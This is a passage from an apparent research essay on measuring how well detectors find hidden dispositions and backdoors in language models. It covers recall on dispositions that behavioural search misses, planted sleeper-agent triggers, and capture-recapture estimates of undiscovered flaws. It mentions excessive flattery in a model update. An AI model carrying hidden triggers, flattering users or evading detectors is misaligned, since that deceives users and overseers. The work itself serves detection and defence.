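These figures assume that the cases are independent, but 30 habits of Tülu 3 would not be, and neither would 30 models that all learned from insecure code. A better collection would take two or three cases from each of a dozen or so models, from different developers and covering different kinds of behaviour. This will be the hardest part to arrange, since few developers publish their training data.

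### Dispositions that a search can't find

Even this test would include only dispositions that a behavioural search can find. Let s be the share of all natural dispositions that such a search can discover. A detector's overall recall is then

s · (recall on discoverable cases) + (1 − s) · (recall on the rest).

If searching can discover 30 percent of naturally arising backdoors and the detector finds half of those, its overall recall could be anything from 15 to 85 percent, because the test doesn't measure recall on the other 70 percent. Recall on those matters more to a developer, who could have found the discoverable ones by searching and wants a detector for the rest.

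It is hard to know which way the bias goes. A disposition that rarely appears in behaviour may also have a small effect on the activations, in which case recall on the rest would be lower. But a planted sleeper agent's trigger has a very large effect inside the model, even though the agent almost never shows its behaviour on ordinary prompts. A guess about the direction would be an unsuitable basis for a safety claim.

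Archived models offer a partial remedy, because developers keep checkpoints and old releases, and people continue to discover flaws in them. A developer could run fixed detectors on every new model, store the reports where nobody can alter them, and open them when users or researchers discover a problem, to see whether the detectors had flagged it. The teaching dataset is one example of a problem discovered later, since its creators tested their models and missed the disposition. The excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be another.

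A wide release also exposes a model to much rarer triggers than a search does. Fifteen SURF searches of 20 rounds produce 108,000 prompts. If those were ordinary prompts, they would have about a 10 percent chance of including a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts. A service that receives ten million prompts a day would get that trigger about ten times a day, although somebody would still have to notice the result.

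Running today's detectors on old models would be quicker than waiting for new flaws, but the test wouldn't be fully blind. People who design detectors have read about the famous failures, and the language models that interpret the results were trained on accounts of them, unless their training data ends before the discovery. The test would also cover only flaws that people noticed. Users complain about flattery, but an applicant who doesn't get an interview can't tell that the company's careers page changed the outcome.

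Two independent searches can also give a rough estimate of how many dispositions remain undiscovered, using a method ecologists use to count animals. If one search finds a dispositions, another finds b, and c of them are the same, the estimated total is a · b / c. Suppose a behavioural search finds 40 dispositions in a model, user reports reveal 20, and eight appear on both lists. The estimated total is 100, of which 52 are known. The true number is probably higher, because conspicuous dispositions are likely to appear on both lists, which lowers the estimate. A detector that had found ten of them, even before anyone else did, would then have a recall of at most about 10 percent.
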